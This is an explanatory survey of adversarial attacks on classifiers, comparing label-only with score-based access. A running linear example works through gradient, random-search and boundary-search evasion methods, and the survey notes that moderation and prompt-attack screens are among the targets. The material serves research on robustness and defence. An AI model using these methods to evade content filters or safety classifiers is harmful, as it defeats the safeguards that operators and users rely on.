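# Attacks on classifiers that return only a label, compared with attacks that use confidence scores

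## What a classifier reveals and what an attacker may want

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, an email or an executable file, to one of a fixed list of classes. Spam filters, malware scanners, face-matching systems and the tools that screen text sent to chatbots are all classifiers. Many people want to defeat these systems. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers do this and what might stop them.

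Much of the research on attacking classifiers assumes that the attacker can see the model's confidence score and how it shifts when the input changes a little. Many deployed systems return only a label, such as yes or no or the name of a class. An attack that works from such answers is called a label-only attack. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) named this category "decision-based" in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, and other papers use the term "hard-label". How much the lack of a score hinders attackers depends on their goal, and above all on whether they have a copy of the model or can only send it inputs.

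### From input to label

Take a model with two inputs, a and b, and two possible answers, "positive" and "negative". ("Positive" might stand for spam, or malware.) It first computes

logit = 0.6a + 0.8b − 1

Training sets the model's parameters, often loosely called its weights, which here are 0.6, 0.8 and −1. The logit can be any real number. The input under attack throughout is (3, 2), and its logit is 1.8 + 1.6 − 1 = 2.4.

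The model then converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 2.4 becomes a probability of 0.917. This probability is a confidence score, a graded output that reflects how strongly the model favours an answer. Finally, the program applies a threshold and returns the label "positive" if the logit is above zero. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of exactly 0.5, so testing whether the probability is above 0.5 gives the same label.

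A neural network for images has a far more complicated first step, which produces one logit for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, and the label is the class with the highest probability. The logistic function is softmax for two classes, with the second logit held at zero.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. In the example, it is the line 0.6a + 0.8b = 1, and (3, 2) lies on its positive side. In a model with many classes, an input is on a boundary when the two largest logits are equal.

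OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a service that checks text and images for harmful content and gives developers both scores and true-or-false labels, called flags. In the sample response for a frame from a war film, violence has a score of 0.86 and the flag "true", while graphic violence has a score of 0.38 and the flag "false". If a developer's website tells its own users only that a post was rejected, those users face a label-only classifier, even though the model is the same.

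### Levels of access

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sorted the answers a model might return into five levels, and later work on copying models has kept the scheme. From most to least informative they are the logits of all classes, the probabilities of all classes, the probabilities of the few likeliest classes, the top label with its probability, and the label alone. Possession of the weights stands above all five. Applied to the running example, with the middle level left out because there are only two classes, the ladder looks like this:

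| What the attacker has | For the input (3, 2) |
|---|---|
| The weights | 0.6, 0.8 and −1, and everything computed from them |
| All logits | 2.4 |
| All probabilities | 0.917 positive, 0.083 negative |
| Top label with its probability | "positive", 0.917 |
| Label alone | "positive" |

With two classes, several of these rows give the same information. The probability of "negative" is 1 − 0.917 = 0.083, and the logit is the natural logarithm of 0.917 / 0.083, or about 2.4. An attacker who sees any score from a two-class model therefore has roughly the logit. The largest loss of information comes at the last row, where a two-class model returns just one bit per query (one input sent and the answer received), according to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024).

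Three terms cover most levels of attacker access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input value. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the model and sees confidence scores, while in a label-only attack the queries return only labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, but only the weights matter for this comparison.

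Real services have differed in how much they reveal. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives three examples from its time. Clarifai's detector for unsafe images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for some of the top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Google Photos labelled pictures without giving scores. The paper also counts a ranked list of labels as label-only access, which stretches the term slightly, since a ranking lets an attacker see a class move up the list.

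Researchers disagree about how much classifiers typically reveal. Brendel and colleagues wrote that real applications rarely expose scores, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, called access to decisions alone the most practical assumption. But Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, wrote that most commercial prediction services return scores for a few likely classes. They may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Brendel and colleagues mention self-driving cars, whereas Suya, Suri and colleagues are thinking of cloud services. Even cloud services vary. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores, while Prompt Shields, a Microsoft tool that checks prompts and documents for attacks on a language model, returns a field called "attackDetected" that is either true or false.

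Extra information should never hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) accordingly treats score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones. Published label-only attacks sometimes do better, though. Suya and colleagues improved an attack that uses the top label and its probability, allowed it 100,000 queries, and found that an existing label-only attack mostly beat it. They had found only one earlier attack designed for that level of access. The most likely explanation is that researchers have neglected this setting, not that the probability is worthless.

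### Why "binary" covers more than two-class models

Most label-only attacks on a model with a thousand classes reduce the problem to one with two outcomes, like an attack on a spam filter. After each query, the attacker needs to know only whether the input has met the attacker's goal.

Chen and colleagues write this down as follows. Let F_c(x) be the probability that the model assigns to class c. Suppose the original input has label c\*, and the attacker will accept any other label. For a changed input x′, define the margin

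S(x′) = (largest F_c(x′) over all classes c other than c\*) − F_c\*(x′)

The attack has succeeded when S(x′) is above zero. At the starting point of the running example, the margin is 0.083 − 0.917 = −0.834. A score-based attacker can track the margin as it approaches zero, while a label-only attacker can learn only its sign, by checking whether the returned label is still c\*.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one chosen label t, and the margin becomes F_t(x′) minus the largest probability among the other classes. The distinction matters a great deal with a thousand classes but disappears with two, because there is only one other label to reach. Ilyas and colleagues call the targeted task strictly harder. A targeted attack also needs a starting point, and *GuidedRay* (2026), a label-only method, assumes that the attacker already has at least one input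 that the model assigns to the target class.

Brendel and colleagues point out that their method works with any yes-or-no criterion the attacker can check, such as whether the original label has dropped out of the top few, or whether a speech recogniser's word-error rate has passed some level. The model also doesn't have to misclassify the changed input. An attack may start from a picture that really shows the target class and that the model classifies correctly.

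### Three goals

The most studied goal is to flip a decision. The attacker starts with an input that the model labels correctly, such as a malicious file, and looks for a small change that makes the label wrong. NIST calls this evasion, and the altered input is an adversarial example. Some real attackers are much less sophisticated than those in the literature. In one case study that NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research papers.

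A second goal is model extraction, which means copying the model. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives. A thief wants a model that does the job well without paying to train one, and does not care whether the copy repeats the original's errors. Someone preparing a further attack needs the copy to behave like the original, errors included, because an adversarial example found on the copy is useful only if it also fools the original. This second attacker measures success by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models agree. The strictest version requires agreement on every possible input. An attacker can't expect to recover the identical weights, since many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs.

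The third goal is to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the training set consisted of one clinic's patients, finding that someone's record was in it reveals that they were a patient there. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, list several related attacks: inferring a person's sensitive attribute, reconstructing training records, and estimating properties of the whole dataset, such as whether the ratio of men to women was 0.1 or 0.9.

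Queries made for one of these goals can also serve another. Searching for a single adversarial example may take a great many queries, and the attacker usually discards the answers afterwards. Duddu and colleagues observe that someone copying the model needs exactly those answers, so the two attackers could share the cost of the queries or trade the data.

### Size of the change and number of queries

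The attacker's task is interesting only if the change to the input, called the perturbation, stays small, because an attacker with no limit could simply replace the input with something else. Papers mostly measure the perturbation's size in one of two ways. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one component. A perturbation of (0.3, −0.4) to the running example has an l2 norm of 0.5 and an l-infinity norm of 0.4.

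In high dimensions, the l-infinity and l2 norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Changing each number by 0.01 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01 but an l2 norm of about 3.9, while changing a single number by 1 gives 1 under both norms.

Some attacks, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Others, such as GuidedRay, look for any successful perturbation under a fixed size limit, using a fixed number of queries. A query count therefore means little unless the reader knows the norm, the size limit and whether the attack was targeted.

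Attacks are usually compared by the number of queries they need, because attackers outside the laboratory also have reasons to limit their queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) notes that web services typically charge for them. In 2018, Clarifai's price started at $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance. Services also limit the rate of requests. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 a minute for Google's vision service. An operator may also notice thousands of nearly identical inputs and block the sender.

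Ilyas and colleagues measured how many queries an attack needs at each level of access. They ran targeted attacks, under the same l-infinity limit, on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the probabilities visible, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. At the prices and rates just quoted, the first would cost about $28 and take six minutes, and the last would cost about $6,500 and take 25 hours. The label-only figure is old and comes from 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other two. In 2025 NIST reported that recent query-based methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, although that covers easier tasks than this one.

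### Whom the threshold hides the score from

All of these query counts assume that the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see what it returns. When a server runs the example model on (3, 2), it computes a score of 2.4, compares it with zero, and returns only the label "positive". An attacker who has the weights can compute the 2.4 directly, without applying the threshold.

A threshold hides the score only from someone who lacks the weights. Whether a model is "label-only" therefore depends on the attacker. The same model can be label-only to its customers and fully open to an employee or to anyone who obtains a leaked copy. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can compute the score.

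An attacker can have a model without being able to read its parameters. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, a sealed part of the processor. The enclave hides the parameters, but the attacker can send as many queries as the hardware can handle, free of charge and unobserved.

An attacker who starts without the weights may also be able to get a substitute for them, for example by training a surrogate model of their own on the labels that the target returns. The attacker can read all of the surrogate's logits, which are useful to the extent that its decision boundary resembles the target's. A successful extraction goes further and, as Jagielski and colleagues note, lets an attacker who began with only query access mount white-box attacks on the copy.

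NIST studies white-box attacks, despite their strong assumptions, because they test a system against the worst case. For a classifier with a threshold, the worst case is an attacker who can see the logit of 2.4 and also knows that it equals 0.6a + 0.8b − 1. This attacker can calculate, without sending a query, which changes to a and b would lower the logit and how fast, and gradient methods start from that calculation.

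## Attacks that rely on a graded output

### Gradient descent on the input

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. With the training examples fixed, they compute how the loss (a measure of the model's error) changes with each weight, then move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. In the running example, the gradient of the logit with respect to the input is (0.6, 0.8) everywhere, so lowering a by 0.1 reduces the logit by 0.06, and lowering b by 0.1 reduces it by 0.08. A neural network's gradient varies with the input, but one forward and one backward pass compute it for every component of a given input.

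Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step, changing every component by the full amount ε that the l-infinity limit allows:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here ∇J is the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input. The attacker wants to raise the loss for the correct label, which in the example means lowering the logit. Both a and b go down by ε, so the logit falls by (0.6 + 0.8)ε = 1.4ε. The label flips once ε passes 2.4 / 1.4, or about 1.71. The method is exact for a linear model, so no other change with the same l-infinity norm lowers the logit further.

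The drop in the logit is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of inputs while the l-infinity norm stays at ε. If a linear model has 150,528 inputs and its weights average 0.001 in absolute value, changing every input by 0.01 can shift the logit by about 1.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is why invisible changes fool image classifiers. They tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25.

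A single gradient step works on a neural network only to the extent that the network is roughly linear along that step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether this holds for networks built from piecewise linear units, which divide the input space into regions where the output is exactly linear. The original input and its adversarial example lay in different regions, and the path between them was much less linear than a path in a random direction. The gradient at the start of a long step can therefore be a poor predictor of the network's output at the end.

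The obvious remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which became a standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ilyas and colleagues write the update as

x_t = Π(x_(t−1) − η · sign(g_t))

where g_t is the gradient, at the current point, of a loss that the attacker wants to lower, and η is the step size. The projection Π moves any component that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. With ε = 1.8 and η = 0.5, the attack on (3, 2) passes through (2.5, 1.5), (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.5). The fourth step would land on (1, 0), which is too far away, so the projection returns (1.2, 0.2). The logit there is −0.12 and the label has flipped.

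Researchers still use PGD to test models trained to resist attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. One of the more robust models classified 75.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under 100 steps of PGD and to 53.6% under AutoAttack, a battery of attacks.

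With many classes, the attacker also has to choose which quantity to push down. One choice is the probability of the correct class. The other is the margin loss,

L(x′) = f_y(x′) − (largest f_k(x′) over all classes k other than y)

where f_k is the logit of class k and y is the correct label. This is the earlier margin with its sign reversed and with logits in place of probabilities, and it drops below zero exactly when the label changes.

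In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) report that when an attack lowers only the correct class's probability, the lost probability spreads over the 999 other ImageNet classes, and the attack moves toward one after another without reaching any. They call this class drift. When they tested one score-based attack on 100 images, it succeeded 98.7% of the time with the margin loss and 85.0% with a loss based on the correct class alone. Nearly all of the difference disappeared when they ran the attack briefly with the correct-class loss and then aimed it at whichever wrong class scored highest. A two-class model has no class drift, because all the lost probability goes to the only other class.

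### Solving for the input

For a linear model, an attacker with the weights doesn't need to descend at all. The decision boundary is a line (a hyperplane, with more inputs), and the shortest way to it runs at a right angle, which is the direction of the weight vector w. The smallest change in l2 norm that reaches the boundary is

δ = −(logit) · w / ‖w‖²

In the example, ‖w‖² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so δ = −2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.44, −1.92). This moves (3, 2) a distance of 2.4, to (1.56, 0.08). The logit there is zero, so the attacker has to move slightly further to change the label.

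The sign method reached the boundary with a largest single change of 1.71, the smallest possible, and an l2 norm of 2.42. The closed form has a largest single change of 1.92 and an l2 norm of 2.4, the smallest possible l2 norm.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the formula to neural networks. The algorithm approximates the network near the current point with a linear function, moves to the nearest point where the approximation changes label, and repeats until the network's label changes. When the input is a single number, this is Newton's method for finding a root. For example, if the logit is x² − 2 and the starting point is x = 3, the logit there is 7 and the slope is 6, so the first step goes to 3 − 7/6 ≈ 1.833. The next two steps reach 1.462 and 1.415, and the boundary is at √2, about 1.414. These steps approach the boundary but never cross it. To get across,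 DeepFool makes the final perturbation 2% larger.

When there are many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between the predicted class and each other class by dividing the gap between the two classes' logits by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the input toward the nearest boundary. This may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class, because the gap to a lower-scoring class can shrink faster as the input changes.

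On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's l2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the sign method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sign method, which is designed for a different norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that their algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. The distance it reports is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

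An attacker or auditor who has a network's weights can use an exact solver to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, or to prove that none exists below a given size. Gradient descent can't guarantee either result. Exact solvers work on the many networks whose units are either off or linear. A mixed-integer program gives each unit a variable that is 0 for off or 1 for on, and writes everything else as linear constraints. An SMT solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, works through the same cases. The number of on-off patterns can double with every added unit, so exact solving is practical mainly for small networks.

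### Steps that have no gradient

A threshold gives an attacker no useful gradient, because its output is flat on both sides of a jump and its slope is therefore zero or undefined everywhere. If the threshold is the model's last step, an attacker who has the weights can instead use the gradient of the logit, the score to which the threshold is applied.

A flat step in the middle of the model is harder to handle. Suppose the program rounds a and b to whole numbers before it computes the logit. The logit at (3, 2) is still 2.4, but small changes to a or b no longer affect it, so the computed gradient is zero. The attacker can run the real model forwards and replace the flat step with a smooth function only when computing gradients. For rounding, a natural substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. For a hard threshold, it might be a steep logistic curve. Researchers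 call this method backward pass differentiable approximation.

With the substitute in place, the gradient is again (0.6, 0.8) and the closed form again gives (1.56, 0.08). The real program rounds this to (2, 0), where the logit is 0.2, so the label has not changed. Solving again from (1.56, 0.08) gives (1.44, −0.08), which rounds to (1, 0), where the logit is −0.4 and the label is "negative". This was not the shortest route, since any point just beyond (1.5, 0.5) would also have worked, but the approximate gradient was good enough. Because the forward pass always uses the real program, the attacker never mistakes a label change in the substitute for one in the model.

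### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker without the weights can measure the slope by changing one component at a time and watching the score. Three queries are enough for the running example:

| Input | Score returned | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.9168 | 2.40 |
| (3.1, 2) | 0.9213 | 2.46 |
| (3, 2.1) | 0.9227 | 2.48 |

The attacker computes the last column as the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Dividing the two increases by 0.1 gives the gradient (0.6, 0.8). The closed form then gives the nearest point where the label flips, (1.56, 0.08), at distance 2.4. This attacker has learned as much from three scores as the other learned from the weights.

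Converting to logits makes the distance estimate more accurate. The raw probabilities rise by 0.0045 and 0.0059, which gives nearly the right direction. But the probability curve flattens as it approaches 1, so applying the same formula to the raw probabilities at (3, 2) overestimates the distance to the 0.5 boundary, giving 5.6. With many classes, an attack can use differences between log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels and leaves a difference between logits. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, describe an attack from 2020 that uses a margin of this form. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reports that taking logarithms cut the average number of queries for its attack, RIBA, from 579 to 107 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

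Logarithms can't restore digits that the service never returned. If it rounded scores to two decimal places, all three rows of the table would show 0.92 and the estimated gradient would be zero. The attacker could then take larger steps. Queries at (4, 2) and (3, 3) return 0.95 and 0.96, which give a direction within three degrees of the true one. The estimate is this close because the model is linear. In a curved model, a larger step measures the average slope over a longer distance, which may be quite different from the slope at the starting point.

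Saturation causes the same trouble even when the service returns more digits. At (15, 5) the logit is 12 and the probability is 0.999994, which rounds to 1.0000 at four decimals. The attacker would have to bring the logit below about 9.9 to change the reported probability.

For images, the main obstacle is the number of components. The usual two-sided estimate for component i is

[F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

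where F is the score, h is a small step and e_i is a change of 1 in that component alone. It takes two queries per component. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 components, so Ilyas and colleagues put the cost of one gradient at 536,406 queries. The first attack to use this approach, according to *Prior Convictions* (2018), dates from 2017. It is called ZOO, and it kept the cost down by updating components in turn instead of waiting for the full gradient.

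Ilyas and colleagues changed all the components at once, in random directions. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimising a function without derivatives:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] · u_i

Each of the n vectors u_i consists of independent draws from a normal distribution, and σ sets how far the queries are from x. The estimate weights each u_i by the change in score from moving along it, so if the score falls, the estimate shifts in the opposite direction.

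Two directions are enough for a rough estimate of the logit's gradient in the running example. For u = (1, −0.5) the slope is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which contributes (0.2, −0.1). For u = (0.2, 1.2) it is 1.08, which contributes (0.216, 1.296). The average is (0.208, 0.598), about 18 degrees away from the true gradient, and more samples would bring it closer. Sampling directions saves queries when the gradient has hundreds of thousands of components, but with only two, measuring each one separately works better.

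The queries come in pairs, one on each side of x, so that the score at x cancels out. Without pairing, every term would include F(x)·u_i / σ. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, so a score of 0.9 would add 900 times a random vector to each term and overwhelm the slope. The distribution of the random vectors seems to matter much less. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) compared normal draws with random choices of +1 and −1 and found little difference.

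NES estimates the gradient of the score's average over random points around x. This average is smooth even where the score has kinks or jumps, although points with a spread as small as 0.001 will seldom reach a jump.

Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries for each gradient estimate and passed the result to PGD. With so few samples in 268,203 dimensions, the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them is roughly 0.01. The attack still works because the errors point in different random directions at each step, while the small correct part accumulates. The median attack used 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 steps.

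Later attacks needed fewer queries. *Prior Convictions* introduced Bandits, which reuses gradient estimates from earlier steps and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) introduced SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient's components because the sign method discards their sizes.

### Random search

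Some score-based attacks never estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding one-pixel-wide vertical stripes to the image, which raise or lower each colour channel by the full ε. At each iteration, the attack picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation of each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. It then queries the model and keeps the change only if the margin loss has fallen. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds.

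Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and no target class, Square Attack succeeded on every image and needed 73 queries on average. SignHunter, the closest competitor, needed 129. Much of the advantage came from changing pixels in squares. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels, with independent signs, the average rose to 401. They attribute the difference to the small square filters in convolutional networks, which respond most strongly to a uniform block.

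Random search uses the score only to decide which of two inputs is better. In the running example, a proposal of (2.9, 2.1) raises the logit to 2.42 and the attacker rejects it, while (2.9, 1.9) lowers it to 2.26 and the attacker keeps it. The size of the difference does not matter, so the attack still works on distorted scores as long as their order is preserved. But if the score is the same before and after a change, the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped.

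Random search also works on models with steps that have no gradient, such as rounding. Suya and colleagues argue that estimating a gradient is meaningless for a non-differentiable model, and they regard building a smooth approximation of one from queries as an open question. Andriushchenko and colleagues assume a smooth loss when they prove that a variant of their method converges, but the attack doesn't require one. The attack can even outperform PGD on models with gradient masking.

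The proof also guarantees only a point where the slope is close to zero, which may not be the best point available. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) repeated a simple local search on the same images with different random seeds. The runs ended at different perturbations of varying quality, which is evidence of many local optima. This may not matter to an attacker who needs only some perturbation within the size limit that changes the label, but it is a problem for anyone trying to measure the smallest such perturbation.

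### When only the top probability is visible

The top class's probability is useful on its own in an untargeted attack. The correct class stays on top until the label flips, so the attacker can track its probability as it falls. But the attacker can't see the runner-up's score, and so can't compute the margin loss. Tariolle and Yger's success rates of 98.7% and 85.0% give some idea of how much less often attacks succeed without it.

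A targeted attack has a worse problem. An attacker who wants a picture of skiers labelled "dog" sees no score for "dog" at the start, so there is nothing to raise. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting at the other end, with a photograph that the model already labels "dog". Their attack alternates between two moves:

1. It pulls the image closer to the picture of the skiers, by shrinking the allowed l-infinity distance from it, while "dog" remains the top label.
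2. It uses NES and PGD to raise the probability of "dog", which makes room for the next pull.

If a step would lose the target label, the attack tries a smaller one, and if that fails, it relaxes the distance limit and shrinks it more slowly. In ImageNet tests, the limit went from 0.5 down to 0.05, and 93.6% of attacks succeeded with only the top label and its probability visible. In a test on Google Cloud Vision, the service gave "dog" a score of 91% for an image that still looked like the original photo of skiers and was within an l-infinity distance of 0.1 from it.

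### Score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

Square Attack is still hard to beat on query counts. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, credits it with a high success rate for only a few dozen queries. RIBA, the attack that gained so much from logarithms, uses extra computation to save queries. After each query, it retrains a small network that predicts the score of any perturbation, and uses the predictions to choose the next one. On CIFAR-10 it needed an average of 107 queries, compared with 147 for Square Attack. Results on ImageNet were mixed. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the ones Square Attack was designed for, RIBA had a lower median (79 versus 102) but a higher average (311 versus 204).

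In one small test, RIBA also did as well as an attack that used the model's weights. On 100 images and a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attack, RIBA succeeded 18% of the time with an average of 1,117 queries. PGD, with exact gradients and up to 10,000 steps, also succeeded 18% of the time. If this holds more widely, an attacker with good scores can do nearly as well as one with the weights, and the model's protection comes from its training.

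*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses the older estimators to search the internal representation of an image generator, so that the changes look like natural image content. With 120 queries at each active step of the generation, NES and two sign-based methods reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to between 12.1% and 14.3%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack that used only surrogate models. None of these attacks limits the norm of its changes, so the figures aren't comparable with Square Attack's.

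Square Attack is weaker when the perturbation has to be very small. In *GSBA^K*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with an l2 limit of 1 and 10,000 queries. Their method succeeded on 76.8% of images, compared with 58.1% for Square Attack. For targeted attacks with a limit of 4 and 20,000 queries, the success rates were 92.2% and 55.5%. The advantage disappeared for untargeted attacks with the looser limit and only 1,000 queries. Their method uses scores to estimate gradients, but its search path, a semicircle from one point on the decision boundary to a closer one, comes from a label-only attack.

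## What a yes-or-no answer hides and what it still gives away

### A function with no slope

A score-based attacker changes the input slightly and watches the score move. In the running example, three queries were enough to find the gradient, (0.6, 0.8). If the service returns only labels, the same three queries produce this:

| Input | Logit (hidden) | Label returned |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2.40 | "positive" |
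| (3.1, 2) | 2.46 | "positive" |
| (3, 2.1) | 2.48 | "positive" |

Both differences are zero, so the attacker's estimate of the gradient is (0, 0). The other score-based methods make no progress either. In NES, the two answers in each pair cancel. Random search rejects every proposal because none lowers the loss.

The label, written as a number, is a step function that is flat on both sides of the decision boundary. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) replaced the logits in a standard attack's loss with the label, which turned the continuous loss surface into constant regions separated by sudden jumps. Minimizing this loss is a combinatorial search, which they considered almost impossible in high dimensions.

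Larger test changes can flip the label. From (3, 2), the attacker must lower a by more than 4 or b by more than 3. A tiny change is enough right beside the boundary, which is why HopSkipJumpAttack measures there.

### Counting the answers

An attacker who asks n yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^n different sequences of answers, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The attacker's conclusion depends only on those answers, so singling out one of N possibilities takes at least log₂ N questions, whatever the questions are about. *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) applies this kind of bound to a learner that can ask any yes-or-no question. A label from a thousand classes could carry up to 10 bits, but most attacks use only one bit.

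Suppose the attacker wants the sign of each component of a gradient in d dimensions. There are 2^d patterns of signs, so certainty takes at least d answers. A similar bound holds for the direction itself. The directions within an angle θ of any one guess make up at most ½ sin^(d−1) θ of all directions. To be sure of ending within θ of the right one, the attacker therefore needs

n ≥ 1 + (d − 1) · log₂(1 / sin θ)

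For θ = 30°, the right-hand side is exactly d, so a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would take at least 268,203 labels. If the attacker needs to succeed only half of the time, this minimum falls by just one label.

The bound falls steeply when a rough direction is enough. It is about 1,950 labels if the cosine of the angle need only be 0.1, and 21 if it need only be 0.01. A cosine of 0.01 is roughly the quality of the estimates that the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues used at each step. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about signs, citing earlier experiments in which recovering the signs of the top 20–30% of gradient components was enough for success rates above 70%.

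In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) turned the counting argument into a theorem about two-class models. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training algorithm, but not the training data. An attack succeeds if it causes at least half of the errors that someone with full knowledge of the model could cause. Each way of perturbing inputs would defeat some share of the models that training might have produced. If the largest such share is s, an attack that succeeds with probability p needs at least log₂(p / s) queries.

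The number of queries in this theorem depends on how uncertain the attacker is about the boundary. When the model's errors lie in one cap of a sphere, in an unknown direction, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, Głuch and Urbanke constructed a task with only two input variables where the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. The attacker has to explore the whole boundary in that task, because finding one part of it gives almost no information about the rest.

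These are lower bounds, and a real attack may need far more queries. An answer carries a full bit only if the attacker considers both outcomes equally likely. If the attacker is already 99% sure of the label, the answer carries 0.08 bits on average, and the three queries near (3, 2) carried almost none. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which concerns attacks on language models, derives the general rule that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks. The counting argument also allows any yes-or-no question, such as "is the third weight above 0.5?", whereas a label shows only which side of the boundary a given input is on.

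### Measuring distance with labels

An attacker can get a full bit from every label by using binary search. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and queries the point halfway between them. Whatever label the classifier returns, one half of the segment has different labels at its ends, and the attacker continues with that half.

In the running example, (0, 0) has a logit of −1 and the label "negative". It is 3.606 away from (3, 2). The search between them goes as follows:

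| Query | Input | Label | The flip is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.50, 1.00) | "positive" | 1.803 and 3.606 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.50) | "negative" | 1.803 and 2.704 |
| 3 | (1.13, 0.75) | "positive" | 2.253 and 2.704 |
| 4 | (0.94, 0.63) | "positive" | 2.479 and 2.704 |
| 5 | (0.84, 0.56) | "negative" | 2.479 and 2.591 |
| 10 | (0.88, 0.59) | "negative" | 2.542 and 2.546 |

After ten labels, the attacker has an input labelled "negative" near (0.88, 0.59), at a distance of about 2.55. Each query halves the interval, which adds one binary digit of precision to the measured distance. Shrinking a gap G to a width η takes log₂(G / η) queries, rounded up, and by the counting argument no other method can guarantee fewer.

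Cheng and colleagues used this measurement to replace the step function with one that changes gradually. For a direction v, the boundary distance g(v) is how far the original input must move in that direction before its label changes. A small turn in v usually changes g(v) only a little, even in their example of a classifier built from decision trees, whose output is piecewise constant. *Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this conversion of a step function into a continuous distance as the core idea of the label-only attacks that estimate gradients.

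A line may cross a curved boundary several times, and binary search finds one of the crossings but not necessarily the nearest. Cheng and colleagues therefore first move outward in equal steps until the label changes, then use binary search only within the last step. This can still miss a crossing if the label changes and changes back between two queries.

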